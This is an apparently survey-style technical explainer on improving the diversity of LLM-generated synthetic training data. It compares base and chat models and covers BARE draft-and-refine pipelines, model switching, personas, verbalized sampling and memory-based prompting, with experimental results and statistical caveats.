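A model that always chose evenly among five tokens would have a branching factor of 5. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base models' branching factor was typically two to five times as high as the chat models'. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a chat model. Giving the base model a short opening typical of a chat model made its branching factor drop quickly. The researchers, like Fortier and colleagues, suggest that post-training mostly steers a model toward predictable paths the base model already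 contains. However, the branching factor counts a choice between two synonyms the same as a choice between two ideas, so it can't show how much of the difference between base and chat models is in meaning.

Item length may explain why metaphors look so much worse than maths problems. A metaphor for time depends mostly on one choice, while a maths problem involves a setting, quantities, a sequence of operations and a question. If a base model picks its most likely option 80% of the time at each of ten independent choices, it picks the most likely option all ten times in only 11% of items. For a chat model that picks its most likely option 97% of the time, the figure is 74%. Real choices aren't independent, and Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, so a longer item adds less variety than this calculation suggests.

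The seed examples strongly affect how varied the output is. In another test, Fortier and colleagues put three metaphors in the prompt before asking the Llama base model for one about time. With common metaphors, such as a rollercoaster or a storm, 82% of the results were about a river and 17% about a thief. With less common ones, such as a library or a kettle, only 27% were about a river, and 71% were spread over 26 other images. With one common metaphor and two less common ones, 64% were about a river. None of the images in the examples became dominant in the results.

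A developer can leave out the most typical examples when choosing seeds, as long as the unusual ones are correct and in the right format. But the seed selection method in *EPSVEC* favored candidates that resembled many real reviews, and it worked much better than no selection. Seeds should probably be typical of the task in form and less typical in content. No experiment here tests that combination, and three seeds can't represent a large subject however they are chosen.

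### Which base models are available

To generate data with a base model, a developer needs one whose weights are public or that a company offers through a service. In 2024 and 2025, Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI released base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. OpenAI has never released the base model behind GPT-4o, so Zhu and colleagues could only use GPT-4o as a chat model. Choosing a base model as the generator can therefore mean giving up a more capable model.

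Base models from different families differ as generators. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had one base model from each of four families write business reviews, with two fixed examples in the prompt. The MAUVE scores were 72.7 for Olmo 3, 44.1 for Llama 3.1, 33.1 for Qwen3 and 27.0 for Gemma 3. The Qwen and Gemma models had about 4 billion parameters and the others 7 or 8 billion, so the scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining data.

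A base model hasn't had post-training, but it may still have been trained on a lot of text in the style of a chat model. Fortier and colleagues found that Qwen3's base model needed less prompting to converge than the others. They suggested that its pretraining data may have included more instructions and answers, but had no direct evidence of this. Olmo 3's base model had 6 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then a second stage of pretraining on 100 billion tokens from a separate mixture of data.

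Synthetic pretraining data, such as the trillions of tokens generated for Trinity Large, makes low diversity harder to avoid, even when a base model is the generator. If chat models generated much of a base model's training text, the base model will learn how often each kind of text appears in their output as well as in human writing.

Before generating a large dataset, a developer can check whether the base model produces more varied items than its chat version. The developer can have each model write a few hundred items from the planned seeds, discard the invalid ones, and count how often the most common idea appears in each model's remaining items. If the two figures are similar, the base model offers little extra variety to make up for its mistakes.

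## Drafting with a base model and refining with a chat model

To get a base model's variety, a developer can have the base model write drafts and then have a chat model correct them. Zhu and colleagues call this pipeline Base-Refine (BARE) and the chat model the refiner.

### The procedure

To make $N$ examples from three seeds, BARE repeats two steps $N$ times:

1. The base model continues a prompt made up of a short task description and the three seeds. It writes one draft, without access to any earlier drafts.
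2. The refiner gets the draft, the seeds and an instruction to correct errors, resolve ambiguities and match the style of the seeds without changing the theme. It returns one rewritten example.

For maths, a draft contains both a problem and its solution. In one case, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model wrote a problem about how many buses a school must rent to take 45 students on a field trip if each bus holds at most 23. In its solution, the model divided 45 by 23, got 1, put the other 22 students in a school van that wasn't in the problem, and gave 1 as the final answer.

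The refiner, the chat version of the same model, kept the question's theme and numbers but added the condition that the school has no van or other vehicle for the remaining students. In its solution, 22 students remain after one bus is full, so the school rents a second bus and the answer is 2.

### Why refining can preserve variety

A chat model that writes a problem from scratch usually chooses a typical topic. When it refines a base model's draft instead, the draft already has a topic. The chat model can still drift toward typical topics as it refines, but the effect on rare kinds of problem should be smaller.

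In the earlier example, 1% of a reference model's problems are about tides, so a set of 100 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the refiner turned 30% of tide problems into shopping problems, that chance would fall to about 50%. Sharpening the model by squaring its probabilities reduced the chance from 63% to 3%.

For maths, the average embedding similarity was 0.313 before refining, 0.305 after Llama refined the data and 0.302 after GPT-4o did. The distribution of similarities also barely changed. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports a similar result for real text, which was slightly more varied after a model rewrote it item by item.

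Refining one item at a time also preserves repetition, because the refiner's input doesn't include the other drafts. On the code task, where the base model had copied phrases from the seeds, similarity was about as high after refining as before.

Results were less consistent on the classification tasks. Refining with Llama raised the average similarity of emails from 0.350 to 0.406, while refining with GPT-4o left it almost unchanged. For newsgroup messages, Llama lowered the average similarity from 0.162 to 0.134, but GPT-4o raised it to 0.285, higher than for messages the Llama chat model wrote from scratch. Refining with Llama raised the indistinguishability rate on all six tasks, for example from 44% to 54% for maths.

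### Results on grade-school maths

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, on 1,000 examples from each source and tested it on the same 500 GSM8K problems. The Llama generators all had 70 billion parameters.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Llama chat model | 17.8% |
| Llama base model | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Human-written GSM8K examples | 26.6% |
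| BARE, refined by the Llama chat model | 29.8% |
| BARE, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Training on the chat model's data made the student worse, while both BARE datasets did better than the human-written one. The 9.2-point gap between the GPT-4o version and the human data is about three standard errors, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain it. As with the rewritten GSM8K problems, though, the gain may come from clearer solutions rather than better problems. Testing this would require GPT-4o to rewrite the solutions to the human problems too.

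### How much the base drafts contribute

BARE drafts with a base model and refines with a chat model, but refining could help even without a base model's drafts. Zhu and colleagues therefore also had refiners correct drafts written by the Llama chat model.

| Author of the drafts | Unrefined | Refined by Llama | Refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat model | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama base model | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

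With Llama as the refiner, BARE scored 12 points higher than unrefined chat data. Refining the chat model's own drafts accounts for 7.6 of those points, and replacing those drafts with a base model's accounts for the other 4.4. Refining left the average similarity of the chat drafts at 0.42, so it can make data more useful without making it more varied.

The evidence that base drafts help is weaker than the evidence that refining helps. With 500 test problems, the 4.4-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent. With GPT-4o as the refiner, the gap is 5 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. Both gaps favor the base drafts, but they share test problems and probably drafts, so they aren't separate confirmations. The standard errors also exclude the chance variation from generating a dataset and training a student only once.

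Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of 22.4% for unrefined chat data in this experiment, but 17.8% in their main results. If 22.4% is correct, BARE's total advantage is only 7.4 points. Refining then accounts for 3 of them and the base drafts for 4.4, and the base drafts are no better than the chat drafts until a refiner corrects them. The abstract's claim that BARE doubles the student's accuracy also depends on the lower figure, since it compares 35.8% with 17.8%.

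The choice of refiner mattered at least as much as the source of the drafts. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as the refiner added 5.4 points for chat drafts and 6 for base drafts. Using GPT-4o to correct the Llama chat model's drafts gave 30.8%, compared with 22.4% when GPT-4o wrote the examples itself. A developer without access to a base model could still benefit from adding a refining step.

### Results on other tasks

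The other five tasks were answering questions about Wikipedia articles, answering questions about medical abstracts, predicting the output of code, detecting spam and sorting newsgroup messages. The spam figures are F1 scores and the rest are accuracies. The last column uses drafts from the 70-billion-parameter base model.

| Task | 8B chat | 8B BARE | 70B chat | 70B BARE | BARE with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
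| Wikipedia questions | 49% | 58% | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| Medical questions | 72% | 73% | 73% | 79% | 63% |
| Code output | 20.6% | 28.1% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.4% |
| Spam | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.846 |
| Newsgroups | 26% | 40% | 30% | 49% | 47% |

With 8-billion-parameter models, BARE did better than the chat model on every task. With 70-billion-parameter models, it did slightly worse on Wikipedia questions and code, and clearly worse on spam. The refined spam data was also worse than the base drafts, which scored 0.819. Refining made the emails more alike, but the 8B refiner did this too and its data worked well, so lost variety alone doesn't explain the poor result.

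A stronger refiner didn't always help. For medical questions, the unrefined 70B drafts gave 73%, and refining them with GPT-4o lowered this to 63%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can be good at generating data without being good at improving it.

Several of these differences could be due to chance. Each question-answering test had only 100 questions, so the 9-point gain for Wikipedia questions with the 8B models is about 1.3 standard errors. The paper's abstract presents the same gain as an 18.4% improvement.

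The newsgroup result is much stronger statistically, with a 19-point gap on 500 test messages for the 70B models. But the variety of the base drafts wasn't enough by itself, since the unrefined 70B drafts gave only 29%. With the 8B models, the unrefined drafts gave 41%, about the same as the refined ones.

### More seeds, more data and newer models

BARE's advantage over the chat model disappeared when more real examples were available. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of GSM8K seed examples from 3 to 3,000 and drew three at random for each prompt. The chat model's data matched BARE's at around 100 seeds. BARE's results ranged from 29.8% to 36.8% with no clear trend. This 7-point range is wider than the 4.4-point gap attributed to the base drafts, which is another reason to treat that gap cautiously.

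Most of the datasets had only 500 or 1,000 examples. In principle, base drafts should matter more in a larger dataset, where a chat model's outputs are more likely to repeat. Zhu and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for two tasks with the 8B models. Students trained on BARE's data scored 23.3% on code and 65.8% on medical questions, compared with 18.1% and 64.5% for students trained on the chat model's data. BARE's advantage was 5.2 points on code, down from 7.5 with 1,000 examples, and 1.3 points on medical questions, up only slightly from 1. All four scores were lower than with 1,000 examples, but the students also trained for two epochs instead of four, so the effect of dataset size is unclear.

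The models date from 2024. A newer refiner would correct more of the mistakes in base drafts, but a newer chat model might also write better data by itself. The important comparison is between base drafts and chat drafts, both corrected by the same current refiner. The later studies of drafting and refining described below don't make this comparison.

### A telecommunications dataset

In *Think Less, Label Better*, a team at Ericsson adapted BARE to write questions and step-by-step answers about faults in mobile networks. Invented steps would make such answers useless, so the team added passages from technical documents. The 14B Qwen3 base model wrote the drafts, and the 8B chat model rewrote them using the three most relevant passages. A filter kept a question and its answer only if the passages supported the answer and contained the technical terms used in it.

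| | Base model only | Base drafts, chat refiner | Chat model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Pairs generated | 386 | 813 | 394 |
| Pairs that passed the filter | 13 (3.4%) | 273 (33.6%) | 303 (76.9%) |

Refining made the base model's drafts usable about ten times as often but somewhat less varied. At these rates, 1,000 usable pairs would take about 29,700 attempts with the base model alone, 3,000 with the combination and 1,300 with the chat model. Each attempt with the combination also needs two model calls, one to write the draft and one to refine it.

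The combination did better on a second dataset, based on technical standards for mobile networks. The questions it generated had an average similarity of 0.36, the same as the base model's, compared with 0.60 for the chat model. It also had the highest pass rate, at 49.2%, compared with 26.8% for the chat model and 21.5% for the base model.

These results, from newer models and a specialized field, support BARE's claim about variety. They are weaker evidence that the data is useful, because the Ericsson team didn't train a student model on any of the datasets. The same 8B chat model wrote the chat-only data, refined the drafts and ran the filter, so the pass rates depend heavily on one model's judgment.

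### Refined drafts as preference data

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, used refined drafts to make the chat model's own answers more varied. For each of 5,535 prompts, they sampled 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its chat version, then had the chat model rewrite the base model's answers. They paired answers that a reward model scored about equally, and in each pair they marked the one less similar to the other answers as preferred. They then trained the chat model on these pairs with DPO.

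The number of meaningfully different answers in ten attempts rose from 2.6 to 6.0 for a Qwen3 model, from 5.6 to 7.4 for Olmo 3 and from 5.2 to 7.4 for Llama 3.1. The base models scored between 8.2 and 8.8. The chat models mostly kept their other abilities, but the share of test prompts on which the Llama model followed every instruction fell from 74% to 68%.

For Olmo 3, using the base answers without rewriting them reduced the score from 7.4 to 6.6. Choosing the pairs at random reduced it to 5.8, barely above the original chat model. So varied answers in the pool did little unless training also rewarded variety. Samuel and colleagues didn't test the method without base answers, so it's uncertain how much those answers contributed, as in the BARE experiments.

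### Switching models while writing

Refining starts after the draft is complete. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, instead had a base model and its chat version write a single text together. At each word boundary, a simple rule decides which of them supplies the next token. Their best rule was:

1. If the chat model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, use the chat model.
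2. Otherwise, use the base model if its most likely token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$.
3. In all other cases, use the chat model.

After "For your summer trip, visit", the base model may give many destinations a reasonable probability, so it generates the next word. After "San", when one continuation is much more likely, the chat model takes over. Raising $\gamma$ has the base model write more of the text and makes the output more varied. The base model writes the most near the beginning, where a few words can determine the topic.

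Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings to measure how quality fell as diversity rose, then scored each method by the area under the resulting curve. Across three open-ended tasks, their method scored 0.403 and the best alternative 0.261. They report a combined gain in diversity and quality of 21.3%. Human raters judged the method's answers more varied than the chat model's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another, and also rated their quality higher.

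Much of the benefit may come from using a base model at all rather than from the rule for switching between models. On one benchmark, switching at random scored 0.451 and the best rule scored 0.474, though more of the variety from random switching was in wording. The same rule applied to two chat models scored only 0.014. That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because methods score higher if they can cover a wide range of diversity levels, and switching between two similar models can't do that.

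The method doesn't remove all the repetition. Wang and colleagues also tested it on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a similar level of quality, 15% of answer pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p sampling. High values of $\gamma$ can also cut answers short, because one of the models produces an end marker too early. A program can detect most of these cases by their length and generate the answer again.

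Nobody has yet shown that this method produces better training data, since Wang and colleagues evaluated only the text itself. It also has a disadvantage for problems with checkable answers, because a model that takes over halfway through must continue from the existing text, while a refiner can change a faulty question, as in the bus example. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* describes a related method that trains a third model to choose which version writes each segment.

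### How a refiner can narrow the data again

A refiner is still a chat model, so its edits can reintroduce a chat model's habits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' and chat models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their essays after expert feedback, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

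The students' revisions were small and moved the essays' embeddings in different directions. All three models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays in the same direction, even when prompted to make minimal edits or correct only grammar. With the minimal-edit prompt, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. An instruction such as BARE's "do not change the theme" therefore doesn't guarantee a light edit.

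A refiner can move all drafts in the same direction without reducing their variety. For example, four drafts might form the corners of a square, with two topics on one axis and two styles on the other. If the refiner moves all four the same distance, they stay as far apart as before. If it rewrites both styles into a third, the four points become two. A count of topics would show no loss, but a student model could now use the uniform style as a shortcut. The intent classifier that failed on categories with only synthetic examples may have used a similar shortcut.

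The refiner can also make the content more conventional. In the bus example, the draft had the unusual idea of putting the remaining students in a van. The refiner could have kept the idea by asking how many students would need the van, but it ruled out the van and produced a standard problem about rounding up. Although this correction is reasonable, many such corrections would leave fewer unusual problems. BARE's prompt may encourage this by asking the refiner to match the style of the same three seeds every time.

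On questions with no single correct answer, the refiner may replace the draft's view with another. When Claude Haiku edited a student's essay for grammar, it changed the claim that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In labeled data, a reversal like this makes the label wrong and the dataset less varied.

Very poor drafts are another risk. In Samuel and colleagues' study, one researcher checked 30 rewritten answers from each model. The rewrite lost the draft's topic in 4 cases for Llama, 2 for Olmo 3 and 9 for Qwen3. Most of the Qwen3 failures came from empty or incoherent drafts. When a draft contains nothing to preserve, the refiner is effectively writing from scratch, so its answer will tend to be typical.

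Discarding bad drafts avoids this problem but can create another if the filter rejects unusual items more often than typical ones. Suppose 4% of drafts are calendar problems, and a filter passes 30% of these and 90% of everything else. Calendar problems would make up only 1.4% of the filtered dataset. Samuel and colleagues removed any answer that scored well below the chat model's average on a reward model. This eliminated 48% to 59% of the answers that had passed the safety filter, depending on the model. If the reward model gives typical text higher scores, as people tend to, some of those answers may have been unusual rather than bad.

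### Checking a refined dataset

A developer can detect many of these problems by keeping the drafts and comparing them with the refined versions. If the refined texts are clearly more similar to each other on average than the drafts were, the refiner has probably removed some variety. If the average similarity hasn't changed, the refiner may still have replaced many styles with one while adding variety elsewhere, or moved the whole dataset away from the intended kind of text.

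The direction of the edits gives more information. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of draft $i$ and $y_i$ the embedding of its refined version, and let $d_i = y_i - x_i$ be the change. For $n$ drafts, the share of the change that all the edits have in common is

$$A = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \right\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}.$$

$A$ is 1 if every edit moves the embedding by the same amount in the same direction, and close to 0 if the edits point in unrelated directions. A high value is a reason to read some of the pairs, because the shared change could be either a useful correction, such as consistent formatting, or an unwanted style.

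Rare kinds of item need a separate check because they have little effect on averages. The developer can label the kind of each draft and each refined item, then count how many items of each kind survived, changed into another kind or failed the filter. A random sample may contain only a few rare drafts, so it is better to select them deliberately. For maths, the operations, number of steps and final answers are also worth comparing.

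Another useful test is to run the refiner on good human-written examples. These need few corrections, so if they become more alike, the refiner's own tendencies are the likely cause. A different refiner, or a prompt that asks for lighter edits, may reduce the effect.

Whether the remaining variety is worth the extra work depends on how well students trained on the data perform. The fairest comparison is between students trained on refined base-model drafts and students trained on the same number of chat-model drafts refined by the same model. It requires several datasets of each type, because a gap of four or five points between two single runs could easily be chance.

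## Prompting a chat model for more varied examples

Many of the most capable models are available only as chat models. The services that offer them don't let developers remove the chat template and sometimes don't let them set the temperature, but developers can still change the prompt.

### Five ways to prompt GPT-4o

Zhu and colleagues used five kinds of prompt to have GPT-4o write emails and grade-school maths problems. The table shows the average embedding similarity of the results, with the Llama 3.1 70B base model for comparison. Lower numbers mean more varied data.

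| Method | What changes | Emails | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing; every request is the same | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| Persona | The model answers as a given person | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| Sequential | The model writes items one after another, each meant to differ from the earlier ones | 0.511 | 0.398 |
| Several in one | One response contains many items | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Changing seeds | Each request gets different examples from a larger set | 0.511 | 0.463 |
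| Llama base model | Independent requests | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Asking for examples one after another in the same conversation, or several in one prompt, keeps earlier items in the context, so the model can avoid repeating them. Using different personas or seeds varies the request, so the most typical answer should vary too.

Asking for several items at once was the only method that helped a lot on both tasks. It closed about 94% of the diversity gap between independent GPT-4o requests and the base model for emails, and 70% for maths. Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't bridge the gap, which seems a little harsh on this method. The comparison also mixes two model families, because Llama chat models often failed to stay on task with these prompts and GPT-4o was used instead.

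Changing the seeds made the maths problems slightly more alike, and the reason is unclear. In the film review experiment, changing the examples for each request helped a base model a lot. Chat models may make less use of the variety in their examples.

The earlier example of five kinds of maths problem shows why asking for several examples in one prompt can work well. After sharpening, 100 separate requests had only a 3% chance of producing a tide problem. Suppose the developer instead makes 25 requests, each for four problems of different kinds, and the model's preferences are otherwise unchanged. Three of the four problems will usually be about shopping, sharing food and travel. The fourth is usually about calendars, but in about one request in 17 it is about tides. The chance of getting at least one tide problem across the 25 requests is therefore about 78%. The gain will be smaller in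 practice, because real models sometimes repeat themselves within a response and quality falls if the list is too long.

### What personas change

Prompting with personas produced the least similar maths problems of any method, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to "flavor text" rather than the problems' content. For example, a florist persona and a mechanic persona can produce the same calculation about different goods. This fits the poor results of training on Jung and colleagues' persona-rich dataset.

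The best case for personas comes from tasks where they can change the substance of an example. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan et al., 2024) prompted a model for maths problems without specifying the type of maths. With a moving company driver as the persona, the model wrote a simple arithmetic problem about whether a truck would need to refuel on a route with three stops. With a chemical kinetics researcher, it wrote an exponential decay problem about how long a compound would take to fall to a quarter of its initial concentration.

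To get enough personas, Ge and colleagues showed a language model web texts and asked it who would be likely to read, write or like each one. This could miss people who leave few traces online, so the researchers also asked the model who might be closely connected to each persona, and repeated this step six times. For instance, a nurse at a children's hospital could lead to a young patient. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion personas.

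A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1.07 million maths problems generated using personas scored 65% on the MATH benchmark, level with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The score alone doesn't show how much the personas contributed, since a million problems from a strong generator could help a small model even without them.

NVIDIA also uses personas. In *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, Meyer and Corneil describe a collection of roughly 53 million, covering seven countries. A statistical model trained on census and similar data first draws each person's age, education, job and location, so that the combinations are realistic. A language model then writes the description. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used these personas to vary the simulated users in tool-use conversations, the requests that a model should refuse, and the logic puzzles.

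When the examples simulate users, the student model has to learn to handle differences between people. In a logic puzzle, the persona changes only the story around the inference, but Meyer and Corneil argue that this is useful because synthetic puzzles otherwise keep reusing the names Alice and Bob. They don't compare models trained with and without the personas.

An independent check of persona prompting was less favorable. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-based instructions with two sets written by people. The persona-based sets were more repetitive by one of its measures, the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a compression program can make the text. Repetitive text compresses more. The ratios were 2.84 and 3.20 for the persona-based sets,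 and 2.58 and 2.47 for the human ones.

They also had models answer 100 creative writing prompts, with and without personas. For DeepSeek-V3, detailed personas lowered the compression ratio from 2.36 to 2.27. Cutting each description to its first few words, such as "a PR manager", gave a ratio of 2.30, so most of the detail made little difference. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both kinds of persona lowered the ratio from 2.77 to 2.71. Without a persona, asking the Llama model for answers about as long as the human ones lowered the ratio to 2.57, though shorter texts tend to score as more diverse anyway.

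Each set contained one answer to each of 100 different prompts, so the test doesn't measure the effect of personas when a developer repeats one prompt thousands of times, which is where they should help most. Answers from detailed and shortened personas became more alike as the prompts got longer, which suggests that a long, detailed prompt can override the persona. The maths prompts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment included three complete examples, which may be why the personas changed little except the setting.

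### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and the probability of each, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities". If typicality bias has made a model keep giving its most typical response, this prompt can change that response from a single well-known joke to a set of different jokes.

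Asking for a plain list of examples should increase variety somewhat. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for the probability of each example works better, because the model then describes the distribution it learned in pretraining. In one test, direct requests for a US state returned California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten attempts were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus.

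The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may differ from its actual chance of giving each answer. A developer can still use them to steer the output by asking only for answers with a probability below 10%, or below 1%. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits gave more varied poems, stories and jokes.

For the synthetic data experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions with each type of prompt. The list and verbalized prompts asked for five questions at a time. Qwen3-32B wrote all the solutions, so differences between the datasets came from the questions. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on each dataset. The table shows the models' average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

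| Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| One per request, after step-by-step thinking | 33.7% |
| One per turn in a continuing conversation | 33.2% |
| Plain list of five | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step thinking | 36.9% |
| Five with probabilities, then more in the same conversation | 37.5% |

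Student models trained on questions from separate requests did worse than they did with no training. Basic verbalized sampling scored 5.5 points higher than that method, with 3.7 points coming from asking for a list and 1.8 from adding probabilities. Adding probabilities gained about 2.7 points when GPT-4.1 generated the questions but only 0.8 when Gemini did. Each combination of method and generator had just one dataset, so a difference this small could be chance. The questions may have differed in difficulty as well as variety.

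In creative writing, diversity scores were 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with verbalized sampling as with direct prompting, and asking for a plain list again produced much of the gain. For jokes, the score rose from 30.0 with direct prompting to 58.8 with a list and 62.5 when the model also gave probabilities. The probabilities seem to have mattered more for stories. On a four-point scale where higher means less alike, people rated pairs of stories 2.74 with direct prompting, 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling.

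*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports weaker results for asking a model to include probabilities with its answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. Llama 8B, listing up to 100 answers, covered 92.4% of the possible ones when asked for all answers and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. A developer who can ask for a long list may therefore gain little from also asking for probabilities. Lists of maths problems have to be shorter, though, so it matters more which five problems the model writes.

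Verbalized sampling doesn't fully restore a base model's diversity. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on poems with the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after preference tuning, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting.

This prompting method can also be combined with a higher temperature, where the service allows one. It increased diversity more in larger models than in smaller ones, and its basic version lowered the quality of the smaller models' poems. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists other prompts with the same aim, including ones that insert random strings or use several languages.

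### Carrying memory from one request to the next

To keep separate requests from repeating one another, Lingo and Chhajer store the accepted items outside the model and use them to write the next prompt. They call the procedure Dynamic Context Evolution. For each batch of five ideas, it works as follows:

1. A program writes a new prompt. This lists the ten most recently accepted ideas, five ideas from overcrowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category so far.
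2. The prompt also includes one of four instructions, used in rotation: fill the smallest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or meet an extreme constraint, such as costing nothing to produce.
3. The model writes five ideas and estimates how likely each one is as a response. The program discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or more as too obvious.
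4. The program embeds the remaining ideas and discards any with a similarity above 0.85 to an idea already in the memory.
5. It adds the rest to the memory.

The first 40% of batches explore widely, and later ones concentrate on gaps.

Lingo and Chhajer tested the parts separately by having GPT-5-mini propose 1,000 ideas for sustainable packaging. The collapse rate is the share of late ideas that nearly repeat early ones. The last column shows the number of groups of related ideas that a clustering program found using a different embedding model.

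| Method | Collapse rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obviousness filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Memory | 0% | 9 |
| Rebuilt prompts | 2.8% | 17 |
| Obviousness filter and memory | 0% | 2 |
| Rebuilt prompts and memory | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18 |

The collapse rates of zero are limited evidence because the memory and the collapse rate use the same similarity threshold and embedding model, so any method that includes the memory will score zero. The rate was also zero with the second embedding model, but with that model it was already below 1% for plain requests.

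The cluster counts are better evidence, and they favor the rebuilt prompts. All three methods that used these prompts produced 17 to 19 clusters. But the counts in the table come from single runs and can vary a lot. In two further runs, plain requests produced 14 and 17 clusters, while the full method produced 18 and 17. The result also depends on the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of three ideas instead of five, plain requests averaged 32.7 clusters and the full method 19.7. Lingo and Chhajer suggest that this setting splits repetitive ideas into many small groups.

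Rebuilding the prompts also means the memory rejects fewer outputs as near-duplicates. The rejection rate fell from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions, and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are more convincing than the collapse rates because they measure what the model wrote before the memory removed anything.

The obviousness filter seems to have rejected very few ideas in the full procedure. It would have rejected 85% of GPT-5-mini's ideas from plain requests, because the model gave them estimates of at least 0.10. In the full run, the program accepted 950 of 1,000 ideas, and the memory accounts for nearly all of the 50 rejections. The full prompt tells the model to aim for estimates below 0.10, so the model may have written less obvious ideas or simply lower numbers. Its estimates were a poor guide to how typical an idea was, since their correlation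 with the idea's distance from the center of the dataset was only −0.065.

The instruction to fill the smallest categories had a different problem, because almost every category looked too small. The model named the categories itself and used 707 labels for 950 ideas. Ideas written under this instruction had the lowest acceptance rate of the four instructions, at 90.8%, while those written under an extreme constraint had the highest, at 98.0%.

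The procedure costs about $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates, including less than a cent for embeddings. Each prompt depends on the previous results, so a developer can't send all the requests at once. A memory with more than 100,000 items would also need a faster search method. The published tests stop at 1,000 candidates per run, which is small for a training dataset. They also don't measure the quality of the ideas, so unusual packaging ideas may not be usable.

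Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers on the generated data, but their test gives little evidence of the data's value. Each classifier predicted the categories that the generator had assigned, and its test items came from the same synthetic dataset as its training items, so each method had a different test. This gives repetitive datasets an advantage, because many of their test items nearly match training items.

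With the number of categories held equal, the classifier for exam questions had an F1 score of 83.8% when trained on data from plain requests and 12.7% with the full method, but it had 355 training examples in the first case and 54 in the second. For packaging, the full method did slightly better, at 19.3% against 17.1%. A useful test would train the classifiers on equal amounts of data and score them all on the same real examples.

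### Retraining the model to choose its content first

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that prompting alone leaves chat models' stories much less varied than those of base models. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models write stories directly, after brainstorming, or several at a time with an instruction to vary them. Writing several at a time generally helped, but not enough to match the base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger chat models usually wrote less varied ones.

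Their remedy changes how the model is trained. It treats writing as two steps: choosing the content, and then putting it into words. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is a description of the content and $y$ is the answer, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z).$$

$R$ is the probability that the model chooses a particular piece of content, and $Q$ is the probability that it then expresses that content in particular words. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes both, so a model that learns good answers from narrow data also learns to choose narrow content. Springer and colleagues try to change $Q$ while leaving $R$ as it was after pretraining.

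One method uses short tags that describe a passage's topic, location, characters and so on. Before pretraining, another language model adds these tags to each passage, and the new model learns to write the tags before the text. The fine-tuning examples also have tags, placed between the prompt and the answer, but the loss there counts almost only the words of the answer, so fine-tuning does little to directly change how the model chooses tags. When given a prompt, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. One story, for example, began with tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein.

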